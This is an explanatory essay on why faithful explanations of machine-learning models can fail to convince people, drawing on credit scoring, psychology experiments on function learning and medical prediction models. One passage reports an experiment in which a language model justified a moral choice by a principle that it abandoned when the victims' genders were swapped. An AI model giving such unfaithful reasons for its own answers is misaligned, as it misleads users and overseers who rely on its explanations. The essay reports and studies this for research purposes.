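# Why faithful explanations of complex models can fail to convince people

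## What makes an explanation faithful, and what makes it convincing?

Machine-learning models are now used in decisions about credit, hiring and medical care, and the field of explainable AI (XAI) looks for ways to explain to people how these models reach their outputs. An explanation can fail because it misdescribes the model, or because it correctly describes a pattern the model uses that the reader finds hard to believe.

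The American credit-scoring company FICO, for example, tells borrowers that paying off a loan may lower their score. *Can Paying off Installment Loans Cause a FICO® Score To Drop?*, on its consumer site myFICO, explains that the score may rise as a borrower pays down a car loan or a student loan. But in FICO's data, people with a nearly repaid loan are less risky than people with no active instalment loan, so paying off the last one can lower the score. The borrower would need to borrow again to regain the lost points. Ethan Dornhelm, who oversaw score development at FICO, adds in *Why Your Credit Score Could Drop When You Pay Off a Loan* (2016) that the effect is small and that repayment usually leaves the score about where it was.

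Borrowers find this hard to accept. In a forum thread titled *Paying off loan lowers score?*, one of them posts the record of a closed loan and asks, "How is that possible?" FICO's explanation is public and nontechnical. A borrower can follow every step and still think the rule absurd, since a credit score ought to reward repaying debts.

### A small loan score

A model is a function: it takes inputs and returns an output. In machine learning, an algorithm fits that function to past examples, where a programmer would otherwise have written the rules by hand. Suppose a lender scores applicants on their annual income, in thousands of dollars, and their years at the same address:

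score = 300 + 2 × income + 4 × years

Someone with an income of $40,000 and five years at one address gets 300 + 80 + 20 = 400 points. This model is linear, so another thousand dollars of income adds 2 points whatever the person's income or time at the address. In a non-linear model, the effect of changing an input depends on that input's value or on other inputs.

Many non-linear models would trouble nobody. A credit score that stopped counting years at an address after the tenth would be non-linear but still monotonic, meaning that raising an input would never reverse the direction in which the score moves. Real credit scores have not always been monotonic. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) retells a case that Winnie Taylor described in a law review in 1980. Applicants got 39 points for living at their address for less than six months, 30 for between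 six months and about a year and a half, and 27 for between a year and a half and about three and a half years. The points did not return to 39 before seven and a half years.

A score can behave this oddly and still be additive, meaning it is a sum of separate contributions, one from each input, however each contribution varies with its input. An interaction breaks additivity. Suppose the lender gives 2 points per thousand dollars of income to people in permanent jobs and 1 point to people on temporary contracts. A rise from 40 to 50 thousand dollars then adds 20 points for one applicant and 10 for another, so no single number describes how much income counts. FICO's rule departs from the simple formula in both ways. The score can climb as the balance falls and then drop when the balance reaches zero, and whether it drops depends on the borrower's other open loans.

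Explanations of such models come in several forms. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. For text, these numbers often appear as a heat map over the words. A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have to differ for the output to change, such as that $5,000 more income would have secured the loan. Written reasons explain the output in sentences, which a language model can produce for its own answers. Any of these may be a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training. Alternatively, people can read the explanation directly from the model, as with the formula above.

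### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. For the lender's formula, the reasoning process is just the arithmetic. For a large model nobody can inspect the process so easily, and researchers often settle for asking whether the explanation correctly describes how the output changes with the inputs. (Some authors use "faithfulness" for something else again. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that work on hallucination often means faithfulness to the user's input.)

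An explanation can have either property without the other.

| | Convinces its reader | Fails to convince its reader |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | "Your credit score fell because you missed payments." | "Your credit score fell because you paid off your last loan." |
| **Unfaithful** | A language model justifies a moral choice by a principle that it drops when the victims' genders change. | A heat map marks random punctuation as the grounds for a decision. |

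The moral choice comes from an experiment in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was given a driving dilemma in which going straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It said it would go straight on, because the numbers were equal and it would follow a principle of "not taking active measures". When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men, which that principle forbids. The stated reason is respectable enough that most readers would accept it, but it does not describe what determined the answer.

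Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heat maps mark random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would believe the sensible-looking maps and doubt the others, so they would make better decisions with the system than without it, even though every map would be false. An explanation can therefore be useful without being faithful. But Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is plausible and unfaithful may be the worst kind in a setting such as a courtroom, where a judge takes the explanation of a reoffending score to be the real reason for it.

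A faithful explanation may also fail because readers misinterpret it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a follow-up paper by Jacovi and Goldberg, examines text classifiers built in two parts. A selector highlights some of the words, and a predictor sees only those words, which makes the highlighting a faithful explanation by the usual standard. But the selector could decide the answer itself and signal it to the predictor, by highlighting the start of the text for one class and the end for another. To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to guess the system's decision from the pattern of highlighting alone. On a set of news articles, it was right between 35 and 42 per cent of the time for three such systems, against 25 per cent by chance. This does not prove that the predictors used the pattern, but nothing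 in the design prevents it. A reader would find the highlighted words random and lose confidence in a decision that may have been reasonable. This differs from the case of FICO's borrower, who understood the explanation but did not believe it.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so it will disagree with the model on some inputs, and Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs. They also think that a designer's claim that a model is inherently interpretable still has to be checked. Researchers had treated attention weights, the numbers that govern how strongly a language model draws on each word, as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on that practice.

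### Testing for faithfulness

Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge faithfulness would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers instead test for consequences that a faithful explanation should have.

Testers can remove inputs. If an explanation identifies the important inputs correctly, the model's confidence should fall when those inputs are removed (comprehensiveness) and hold up when only they remain (sufficiency). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) notes that removal can also take away useful context or create inputs unlike those the model normally receives. The problem arises even with the small loan score, because an applicant cannot lack an income value and the tester has to fill in something.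 Replacing the income of the applicant above with zero lowers the score by 80 points, while replacing it with an average income of, say, 45 thousand raises it by 10. Heat maps also rely on the assumption that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another, which is false when they interact.

When an explanation is itself a small model, such as a short formula fitted around one applicant, researchers can check how often it agrees with the large model on similar cases. LIME, a widely used post hoc method, is designed to produce explanations with this kind of local agreement. Such agreement is useful, but two different calculations can give the same answers. Treating it as proof of faithfulness in the full sense requires assuming that models which make the same predictions also reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg state this assumption without judging whether it is sound.

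The remaining test is closest to what users want from an explanation: does it help someone predict what the model will do when the inputs change? Mayne and colleagues measured this for 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions, about matters such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. In most of the datasets the two questions in a pair were real records that differed in at most two features. Earlier tests had mostly varied one thing at a time, which cannot show whether an explanation captures interactions. Five other language models, standing in for human readers, predicted the answer to the changed question with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

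gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70 per cent of the time unaided and 79 per cent with the explanation, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent, so their written reasons do contain information about their behaviour, but most of the predictors' mistakes remain. Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors answered wrongly after reading them. GPT-5.2's principle about active measures was one of these.

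Different tests of faithfulness measure different things. Sun trained language models to score better on one measure of faithfulness for their step-by-step reasoning and found that the gains did not consistently carry over to other measures. So readers learn little from a claim that an explanation is "faithful" unless they know which test was used.

Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness. Researchers ask people to rate explanations, or they compute how much the features marked by an explanation overlap with those marked by human annotators for the same task. Strictly, this overlap measures agreement with what people expect, but it is used as a proxy for how convincing an explanation is. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) cites a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative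 evaluation, 68 used plausibility, making it the most common of the twelve criteria. An explanation can have high overlap with human annotations without being highly faithful. When Sun compared three kinds of highlighting, the kind that did best on most measures showed a trade-off between comprehensiveness and agreement with human annotations.

### Inscrutable and nonintuitive

Selbst and Barocas distinguish two complaints that people often confuse when they call a model a black box. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that a person cannot work through them to predict the output for a given input. A model is nonintuitive when people can state its relationships clearly but cannot find a sensible explanation for them.

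Selbst and Barocas chose the word "nonintuitive" rather than "unintuitive" or "counterintuitive". In their usage, an unintuitive result is one that people would not have expected but easily understand once someone explains it. A counterintuitive result is the opposite of what people expected. A nonintuitive result is one that people cannot use intuition to understand. FICO's rule is counterintuitive to most borrowers, and perhaps only unintuitive to those who accept Dornhelm's reason, that people who keep several kinds of account in good order turn out to be lower risks. Selbst and Barocas take their example of a nonintuitive result from the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers choosing which style of shoe to advertise to people based on the fruit they eat at breakfast.

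Most explanation methods address inscrutability, and they can fully succeed at that without solving the other problem. Selbst and Barocas discuss a study which found that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. A hiring model might have thousands of rules, and a post hoc method might correctly show that the choice of browser decided one applicant's case. The hiring manager could then state the rule in a line and predict how the model would treat a similar applicant, but would still not know whether the choice of browser is a good reason to hire anyone.

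One can always make up a story to explain a pattern, for example that people who install their own browser choose more carefully. An executive at the company involved said roughly that. Selbst and Barocas recall a well-known finding that an image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They admit that while writing their article they disagreed about which animal had been standing in the snow, and either version sounded right. Expert knowledge does not always help. If a model of pneumonia risk turned out to depend on a diagnosis of skin cancer, a doctor could neither dismiss the pattern as an accident of the data nor fit it to anything known about the disease. Insisting on causes instead of correlations would not help either, because the causes of what people do can be just as strange. Selbst and Barocas propose looking beyond the model, to documentation of how its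 developers built it.

### Trust and reliance

A reader who rejects an explanation may lose trust in the model or may stop relying on it. Trust is an attitude, which researchers measure with questionnaires, while reliance is how far a person's behaviour follows the model's output. A common measure of reliance is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the model's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If someone values a house at $200,000, sees a model's estimate of $300,000 and settles on $250,000, the weight is 0.5.

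Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue that studies of explanation have often confused trust with reliance. They cite an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which explanations reportedly increased trust, and another on university admissions in which they reportedly left it unchanged. The first measured how often people followed the machine, while the second used a survey, so the results do not conflict. Researchers cannot infer trust from reliance, or reliance from trust, because workload, self-confidence and the stakes of the task also affect whether people follow advice. In one older experiment, people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a review of how researchers measure trust, also found several studies in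 which what people reported did not match what they did.

Trust in a single decision can also differ from trust in the system. A loan officer who has trusted a scoring model for years may still overrule it on an application where its explanation looks absurd.

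## What do people expect a model to do?

A loan officer can find an explanation absurd only if they already have some idea of how income, debts or time at an address should affect a score. Part of that idea comes from knowing about lending, and part comes from general assumptions that people make about how one quantity depends on another, even when they know nothing about either. Psychologists study these assumptions in function-learning experiments. Participants repeatedly see a value of one quantity, guess the value of another and find out the right answer. The researchers then ask them for predictions about values they have not seen.

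### Rising straight lines

*A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) reviews about fifty years of research on how people learn relationships between variables. People learn straight lines more easily than curves, and rising lines more easily than falling ones. Curves that change direction are harder to learn than curves that don't. In one experiment, the average error was 0.18 for a straight line, 0.28 for a quadratic curve and 0.68 for a relationship that went up and down in cycles.

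People also tend to extrapolate in a straight line. After training on examples from a quadratic curve, people made predictions beyond those examples that fell, on average, between the true curve and a straight line through the nearest examples. Someone whose credit score has risen as they paid down a loan would probably expect it to keep rising when the balance reaches zero, but under FICO's rule it can fall at that point.

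How easily people learn a relationship is only indirect evidence of what they assumed beforehand. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish, who co-wrote the review, measured these assumptions more directly in 2007 with Stephan Lewandowsky, in an experiment that resembles the game of whispering a message down a line. They arranged 288 psychology students in 32 chains of nine. Each student saw a horizontal bar on a screen, used a slider to set the height of a vertical bar, and then saw the correct height beside it. After fifty of these trials, the student did fifty more without correction. The answers from the second fifty became the "correct" heights for the next student in the chain. The students did not know that their answers would be passed on.

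Eight chains started from each of four patterns: a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve and random pairs of numbers. Of the 32 chains, 28 settled on a rising straight line, usually within a few generations. Three settled on a falling line, including two that had started with one, and one chain never settled.

The end point reveals the learners' prior beliefs because every learner brings those beliefs to the task, while only the first learner sees the original data. A learner who follows Bayes' rule weighs each possible relationship by how likely it seemed beforehand and how well it fits the examples:

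p(relationship | examples) ∝ p(examples | relationship) × p(relationship)

Suppose learners consider only a rising line and a falling line, start out thinking the rising line four times as likely (0.8 against 0.2), and see examples that look as if they came from the wrong line one time in five. They weight each line by its starting probability times the chance that it would produce such examples, then choose in proportion to the weights. When the examples appear to fall, both lines have a weight of 0.16 (0.8 × 0.2), so learners pick each half the time. When the examples appear to rise, the weights are 0.64 for the rising line and 0.04 for the falling line, so learners pick the rising line 94 per cent of the time.

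If the true line is falling, the first learner therefore picks a rising line with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.94 = 0.59. The probability is 0.74 for the second learner, who sees only the first one's answers, and 0.79 for the third, and it levels off at 0.80. If the true line is rising, the probability starts at 0.85 and drops to the same 0.80, which is the probability the learners gave a rising line before they saw any data. Griffiths and Kalish had already proved that this happens under fairly general conditions, provided the learners share the same prior beliefs, follow Bayes' rule and pick relationships in proportion to the resulting probabilities.

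Real students may not meet those conditions, but the interpretation is supported by the fact that the chains ended at the relationship people had found easiest to learn in earlier experiments. The bars had no labels, however, so the result concerns what people assume when they don't know what the bars represent. With labels, they might use what they already know, such as that more salt does not always make food taste better. A chain also magnifies a bias by applying it nine times, and a single person with plenty of examples may follow them quite well.

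The bias appears early in life. In *Preschool Children's Learning and Generalization of Continuous Causal Functions*, Zhou, Gelpí and colleagues showed 48 children aged four and five a machine that played music for longer or shorter depending on the size of the block on top of it. After seeing it play with five blocks, the children said which of two new blocks would make the music last longer, or whether the two would be equal. They did this for several pairs. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

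| How the music depended on block size | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Rose steadily with size | 84% |
| Jumped from short to long at one size | 66% |
| Fell steadily with size | 31% |
| Longest for middle-sized blocks | 18% |

Every child saw the steadily rising machine first, which may have made the other machines harder. Children who passed a memory check did better on the falling line, at 58 per cent.

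That suggests people in these experiments may forget curves rather than disbelieve in them. *Simplicity Bias in the Estimation of Causal Functions* (Little and Shiffrin, 2009) removed most of the burden on memory by leaving all the data on the screen. Five graduate students each looked at 108 scatterplots of noisy data and marked where they thought the true relationship ran. All five still leaned towards simple functions, three of them towards sloping straight lines and two towards flat ones. Five people are very few, but the bias evidently does not depend on forgetting. It was not a mistake either, since a statistical method applied to the same data also preferred simple functions for many of the plots, because a curve that passes close to every point also follows the noise.

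### Learning that the line bends

People can stop expecting a straight line when they have reason to. In Little and Shiffrin's experiment, all five students drew more complex functions when the data were more complex. According to Lucas and colleagues, people can learn even cyclic relationships with enough feedback. They also describe an experiment in which firefighters learned how wind speed and the slope of the ground affect the spread of a fire. The firefighters learned one relationship for ordinary forest fires and another for back burns, which crews light deliberately to limit the damage from later fires, and they used whichever one matched the label. This is an interaction, since the effect of the wind depends on the kind of fire.

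*Representational Principles of Function Generalization* (León-Villagrá, 2020) argues that the biases are more flexible than earlier research suggested. When people know that a series of tasks shares a structure, they carry over the type of function they learned in earlier tasks. They can also combine simple functions into more complicated ones.

These learners had many examples, or a label that told them which rule applied, but a person who receives an explanation of one decision usually has neither. The FICO borrower sees the score drop once, when the loan closes, and has only the company's word that other people's scores behave the same way.

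### Miles per gallon

Knowing the formula does not always help. American drivers compare cars by miles per gallon, and the fuel a car uses is the distance divided by that number. Over 100 miles, going from 10 to 20 miles per gallon cuts consumption from 10 gallons to 5, which saves 5 gallons. Going from 25 to 50 cuts it from 4 gallons to 2 and saves only 2, though it looks like the bigger improvement.

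Over a fixed distance, the fuel a car uses depends only on its miles per gallon. The relationship is monotonic, and anyone who can divide can work it out. Yet when 77 American college students ranked five changes of car by the fuel each would save, 60 per cent ranked them by the difference in miles per gallon, and 1 per cent by the fuel actually saved. Most put a change from 34 to 50 miles per gallon at the top, although a change from 18 to 28 saves more than twice as much fuel.

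A different unit makes the problem easier. In a survey, people chose whether a town would save more fuel by replacing cars that get 15 miles per gallon with ones that get 19, or by replacing an equal number that get 34 with ones that get 44. Replacing the less efficient cars saves about twice as much. Only 25 per cent of people chose this when they saw miles per gallon alone, but 64 per cent of another group did when they also saw gallons per 100 miles. Fuel use rises in a straight line with gallons per 100 miles, so the assumption that misled the first group gives the right answer in that unit.

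A feature attribution for a model that predicts fuel use might correctly show that, over 10,000 miles, improving a truck from 12 to 14 miles per gallon saves 119 gallons, while improving a small car from 28 to 40 saves 107. A reader who goes by the difference in miles per gallon would think the model had made a mistake.

### Several inputs at once

Interactions are harder still. The lender's score had an interaction between income and type of contract. If the extra weight it gave to income from a permanent job also depended on the applicant's age, three variables would interact. If each variable has two possible values, each added variable doubles the number of cases to compare, from 4 with two variables to 8 with three, then 16 and 32.

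Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how many interacting variables people can follow in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). The participants were 30 academics, according to *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a University of Queensland news release about the work. Each had to complete a partial description of an interaction so that it matched a set of bar graphs. Accuracy and speed dropped markedly from three variables to four, and people working with four made remarks such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". With five variables, they did no better than chance.

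The limit applies to variables that a person must consider together, and Halford's team designed the task so that people could not easily split it into smaller steps. People may therefore be able to manage a model with fifty inputs whose effects simply add up, but not a single rule that ties five inputs together. Halford also warned that people under such a load may simplify the task and not take everything into account. A reader of an explanation could do the same, and then judge the model by a rule it does not use.

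Simple linear formulas can predict many expert judgements well, even though experts often say that they weigh cues in combination, as when a symptom matters only if another one is present. The management researcher Yoav Ganzach reports a common view that novices use simple linear strategies while experts let the weight of one cue depend on the others. But in *Man versus model of man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg reviewed ten years of research into clinical judgement and found that, for many common decisions, a linear formula predicted an expert's answers about as well as the expert's own consistency allowed. When radiologists judged from X-ray signs whether stomach ulcers were malignant, for example, many did use the signs in combination, but a weighted sum of the signs predicted most of the variation in their diagnoses.

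Linear formulas often predict the outcome itself better than the experts do. In Goldberg's diagnostic task, formulas fitted to clinicians' judgements were generally more accurate than the clinicians. Robyn Dawes reports in a review, *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, that a formula may beat clinical intuition even when its weights have not been optimized.

Experts can give answers close to a weighted sum without thinking in weighted sums. Suppose a judge rates two qualities from 1 to 3 and multiplies the ratings, so that the effect of each quality always depends on the other. The formula 2 × first + 2 × second − 4 matches this judge's scores exactly in five of the nine possible cases and misses by one point in the other four. It accounts for 92 per cent of the variance in the scores, even though the judge multiplies the ratings rather than adding them. Some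 experts detectably combine factors so that the effect of one depends on another. Slovic (1969), in *Analyzing the expert judge*, had two stockbrokers rate the growth prospects of shares from 11 factors, and found that both did this to a substantial degree. So an expert may describe their own method correctly and still give answers close to a weighted sum. When a model's outputs are far from any weighted sum, that expert is likely to disagree with many of them.

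### What people want from an explanation

People have preferences about explanations as well as the relationships they describe, and they like causes that form a story. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, describes an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people estimated the chance that the United States would break off relations with the Soviet Union. Their estimates were higher when the break was described as following a Soviet invasion of Poland, although a break after an invasion cannot be more probable than a break for any reason. Jury decisions have also varied with whether witnesses appeared in random order or in an order that told a causal story.

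Lombrozo's own experiments concern simplicity, which she measured by counting causes. She told students about an alien with two symptoms. One disease would cause both symptoms, and two other diseases would each cause one. With no further information, 96 per cent of the students found the single disease the most satisfying explanation. That is reasonable if all three diseases are equally rare, so in the next experiment she said how common each one was. In the most extreme version, 50 of 750 aliens had the single disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two. An alien was therefore about ten times as likely to have both common diseases as to have the single rare one. Even then, 39 per cent chose the single disease.

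Across all the versions, the students responded to the odds, but as if the simpler explanation had started out about four times as likely as the other. In a further experiment, those who chose the single disease against the odds also tended to overestimate how common it was. Much of the preference disappeared when Lombrozo did the calculation for the students. At odds of three to two against the single disease, 61 per cent chose it when they had to work out how many aliens would have both of the other diseases, but 17 per cent did when she gave them that number. As with gallons per 100 miles, people followed the evidence once they could see directly what it implied.

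Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's more recent experiments, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, found one source of the preference by asking people to compare explanations that specified which causes were absent as well as which were present. Suppose a clock has two faults. One defect would produce both, two other defects would produce one each, and each defect is present in 80 per cent of clocks. If one ignores absent causes, the single defect is more probable, at 80 per cent against 64 (0.8 × 0.8). But the full single-defect explanation also requires the other two defects to be absent, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2 per cent. The two-defect explanation requires only one absence, so its probability is 12.8 per cent, four times as high. In three studies with 982 people, participants tended to ignore the absences, though less so when the researchers described an absence as producing an effect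 of its own. This may be another reason why people find it hard to accept FICO's rule, under which the score falls because of a loan that the borrower no longer has.

People do not always prefer simpler explanations. In a 2017 study, Zemla and colleagues asked people about real events, such as why China's population had not fallen after 35 years of the one-child policy. People preferred answers that gave several reasons, such as that some groups were exempt and that the Chinese were also living longer. Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. In their first study, 286 people read about events such as a university's successful year, described with either one detail or three, and rated how complex a satisfying explanation would have to be on a scale from 1 to 9.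 The average was 4.95 for the short descriptions and 5.59 for the long ones. The difference is modest, and some of it may arise because three facts need more explaining than one. But later studies, in which people wrote explanations themselves or judged ones they were given, found results in the same direction.

*Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* presents evidence that people take simplicity as a sign that an explanation was likely to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the facts well, which may explain why they have both preferences. People favoured simple explanations more strongly for physical systems than for social ones, and more strongly where causes always produce their effects than where chance plays a part. A driver may therefore accept one reason why an engine will not start, while an applicant turned down by a bank may want more than one.

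## How do non-linear models come to rely on patterns people do not expect?

Unless its designers build in a preference for rising straight lines, a learning algorithm can use any pattern that reduces its errors on past examples. Selbst and Barocas think machine learning is most valuable where it finds true patterns that nobody would have imagined.

A strange pattern may hold generally, only while people keep acting as they did when researchers collected the data, or only in one dataset. A hospital or a bank needs to know which, but a faithful explanation looks equally odd in all three cases. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal version of this argument. It distinguishes the rule that gives the right answers from the rule that the model follows, and notes that most explanation methods work from the model's rule alone. Such an explanation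 can teach people what the model does, but they need to add their own knowledge of the task to find out where the model is wrong.

### Records of past decisions

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but a less accurate method that produced readable rules had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

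According to Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma a serious risk factor. People with asthma probably noticed breathing trouble sooner and reached a hospital faster, and staff probably admitted them at once, sometimes to intensive care. This treatment would have worked so well that fewer of them died.

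As an invented example, suppose that pneumonia kills 20 per cent of asthma patients who stay at home, 5 per cent of those in intensive care and 10 per cent of all other patients. If every asthma patient in the records went to intensive care, a model trained on those records will correctly put their risk at 5 per cent. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would send the asthma patients first, because their predicted risk is lowest, and their actual risk would rise to 20 per cent.

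The project's researchers decided against using the neural networks. They could have corrected the asthma pattern, but they could not see what else the networks had learned that might endanger patients. They instead chose logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but as a negative weight that they could easily find and change.

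Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a non-linear model to the records of 14,199 of these patients, using a type of model whose parts people can read as separate graphs. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect the same cause, since these patients may also get earlier and more aggressive care.

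Record-keeping habits also create patterns. In the same data, 91 per cent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, the code for a rate that was normal or not measured. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, so the model's graph for heart rate is meaningless in that range, where most people's heart rates fall. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with no blood urea nitrogen test result, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well.

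Treatment rules can create jumps and reversals in risk that a straight line cannot fit. If doctors start a treatment when a test result reaches 3.0, a treated patient at 3.1 may be slightly sicker than an untreated one at 2.9 but more likely to survive. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) used a readable model to look for such effects. It found that round-number thresholds can produce jumps in the risk of death, as well as paradoxes in which risk moves in the opposite direction from what the illness alone would cause. These anomalies persist despite advances in medicine. A flexible model will fit them, and a reader who expects risk to rise steadily as test results get worse will think the model is wrong.

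Caruana points out that whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on what the model is used for. An insurer forecasting deaths under current care should include the pattern, but a hospital deciding whom to admit should not.

Later studies suggest that the doctors' explanation, that the pattern held only under past practice, may be incomplete. In *Asthma Associated with Decreased Sepsis-Related Mortality*, Zein and Erzurum (2017) compared about 23,000 people with asthma and 204,000 without it, all of whom were in American hospitals in 2012 with pneumonia, urinary infections or skin infections. After adjustment for age, income, other illnesses and other factors, the odds of dying in hospital were 59 per cent lower for those with asthma. Their odds of entering intensive care were also 20 per cent lower, the reverse of what the doctors described. Zein and Erzurum suspect that the immune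 activity involved in asthma helps the body fight infection.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, studied people with severe sepsis who were already in intensive care. Within 28 days, 34 per cent of the 2,327 patients without asthma had died, compared with 22 per cent of the 125 with stable asthma and 35 per cent of the 17 having an acute asthma attack. A meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, found that people with asthma had 22 per cent lower odds of death.

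None of this shows that asthma patients with pneumonia would be safe at home, since both hospital studies followed people under treatment. People with asthma may also arrive at the hospital earlier or with milder infections, which would make them look protected when they are not. But some of the effect may come from asthma itself rather than the care.

### Inputs that cancel noise

An input can improve a model's predictions even if it has nothing to do with the outcome. Suppose one instrument picks up a signal mixed with noise, while another picks up only the noise. If the signal is 3 and the noise is 2, input one reads 5 and input two reads 2. Subtracting them recovers the 3. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 4, input one reads 5 again, but input two reads 4 and the subtraction gives 1. The best model is therefore

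score = 1 × input one − 1 × input two

Input two gets as large a weight as input one, although it does not help predict the signal on its own. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. The formula is linear, so surprising patterns can arise without non-linearity.

A suppressor's weight can even be larger than that of the informative input. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best weights when the noise in the two inputs is correlated but not identical. For every unit of weight on input one, input two gets

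−c × s₁ / s₂

where c is the correlation between the two noises, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, a measure of their typical size. If the correlation is 0.8 and the noise in input one is three times as large as the noise in input two, input two gets a weight of −2.4.

Wilming and colleagues then worked out what popular explanation methods produce for this model. LIME, counterfactual explanations and the attribution method SHAP all assign some importance to the suppressor, as do tests that remove an input or shuffle its values. The methods that assign it no importance all use correlations in the training data as well as the model.

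Wilming and colleagues think the other methods are wrong because, by their definition, an important input must be statistically associated with the outcome. But that requirement concerns the task, not the model. The model's output does change when input two changes, so an attribution that gives input two a large weight is faithful to the model. The dispute is about what people want to learn from an attribution. Experts usually want to check the model against what they know, and they may lose trust in an excellent model when they see a large weight on an input they know to be irrelevant. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) concludes that experts cannot straightforwardly use such attributions to judge whether a model is correct.

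Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an everyday example. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast against instructions. In their simplified model,

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × grams of carbohydrate eaten + 40 if the patient has diabetes + random variation

The random variation has a standard deviation of 10, and 15 per cent of patients have diabetes, regardless of what they ate that morning. Suppose two patients both have a reading of 135. One ate 20 grams of carbohydrate, so the formula gives 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, and the probability of diabetes is over 99 per cent. The other ate 100 grams, so the formula gives 125 without diabetes and 165 with it, and the probability is below 1 per cent.

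A faithful explanation of the second result would be that the large breakfast lowered the predicted risk. This inference is correct because the breakfast accounts for the high reading, although it would be absurd as a claim about how large breakfasts affect health. The pattern also reflects a real effect, since carbohydrates raise blood glucose whether or not a hospital changes its procedures.

Martin and Haufe propose an attribution method that uses a diagram of what causes what. The method gives breakfast no importance, which agrees with what doctors believe about diabetes. But someone who concluded from this that breakfast did not matter could not explain why the two patients get such different predictions.

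Suppressors are harder to recognise in a non-linear model. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, construct a problem with two signals. Some noise adds to one signal and subtracts from the other, and a third input contains only the noise. The right answer depends on whether the two signals have the same sign, so the best model removes the noise and multiplies:

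score = (input one − input three) × (input two + input three)

With signals of 3 and 1, the score is 3. Raising input three alone by 0.1 gives 2.9 × 1.1 = 3.19, so input three appears to raise the score. With signals of 1 and 3, the score is also 3, but the same change gives 0.9 × 3.1 = 2.79, so input three appears to lower it. The suppressor in the linear model had the same weight in every case, but here an expert who looked at a few explanations would see an irrelevant input that sometimes counts for the answer and sometimes against it. In simulations of this problem, LIME and SHAP gave input three substantial importance, while a new method by Gjølbye and colleagues, which again uses the training data, reduced that importance almost to zero.

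The same thing could happen with real measurements. Gjølbye and colleagues suggest that a model predicting epilepsy from activity in one brain region may also need a recording from an unaffected region to cancel the noise. An image classifier may use the background to correct for lighting, according to *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026). A heat map would then highlight the unaffected brain region or the image background.

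### Signals people cannot perceive

Image classifiers can use details too faint for people to see. Tiny changes to a photograph, invisible to a person, can make a classifier mistake a dog for a cat. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that these changes alter real evidence that people don't notice. Many researchers had previously treated such mistakes as a malfunction.

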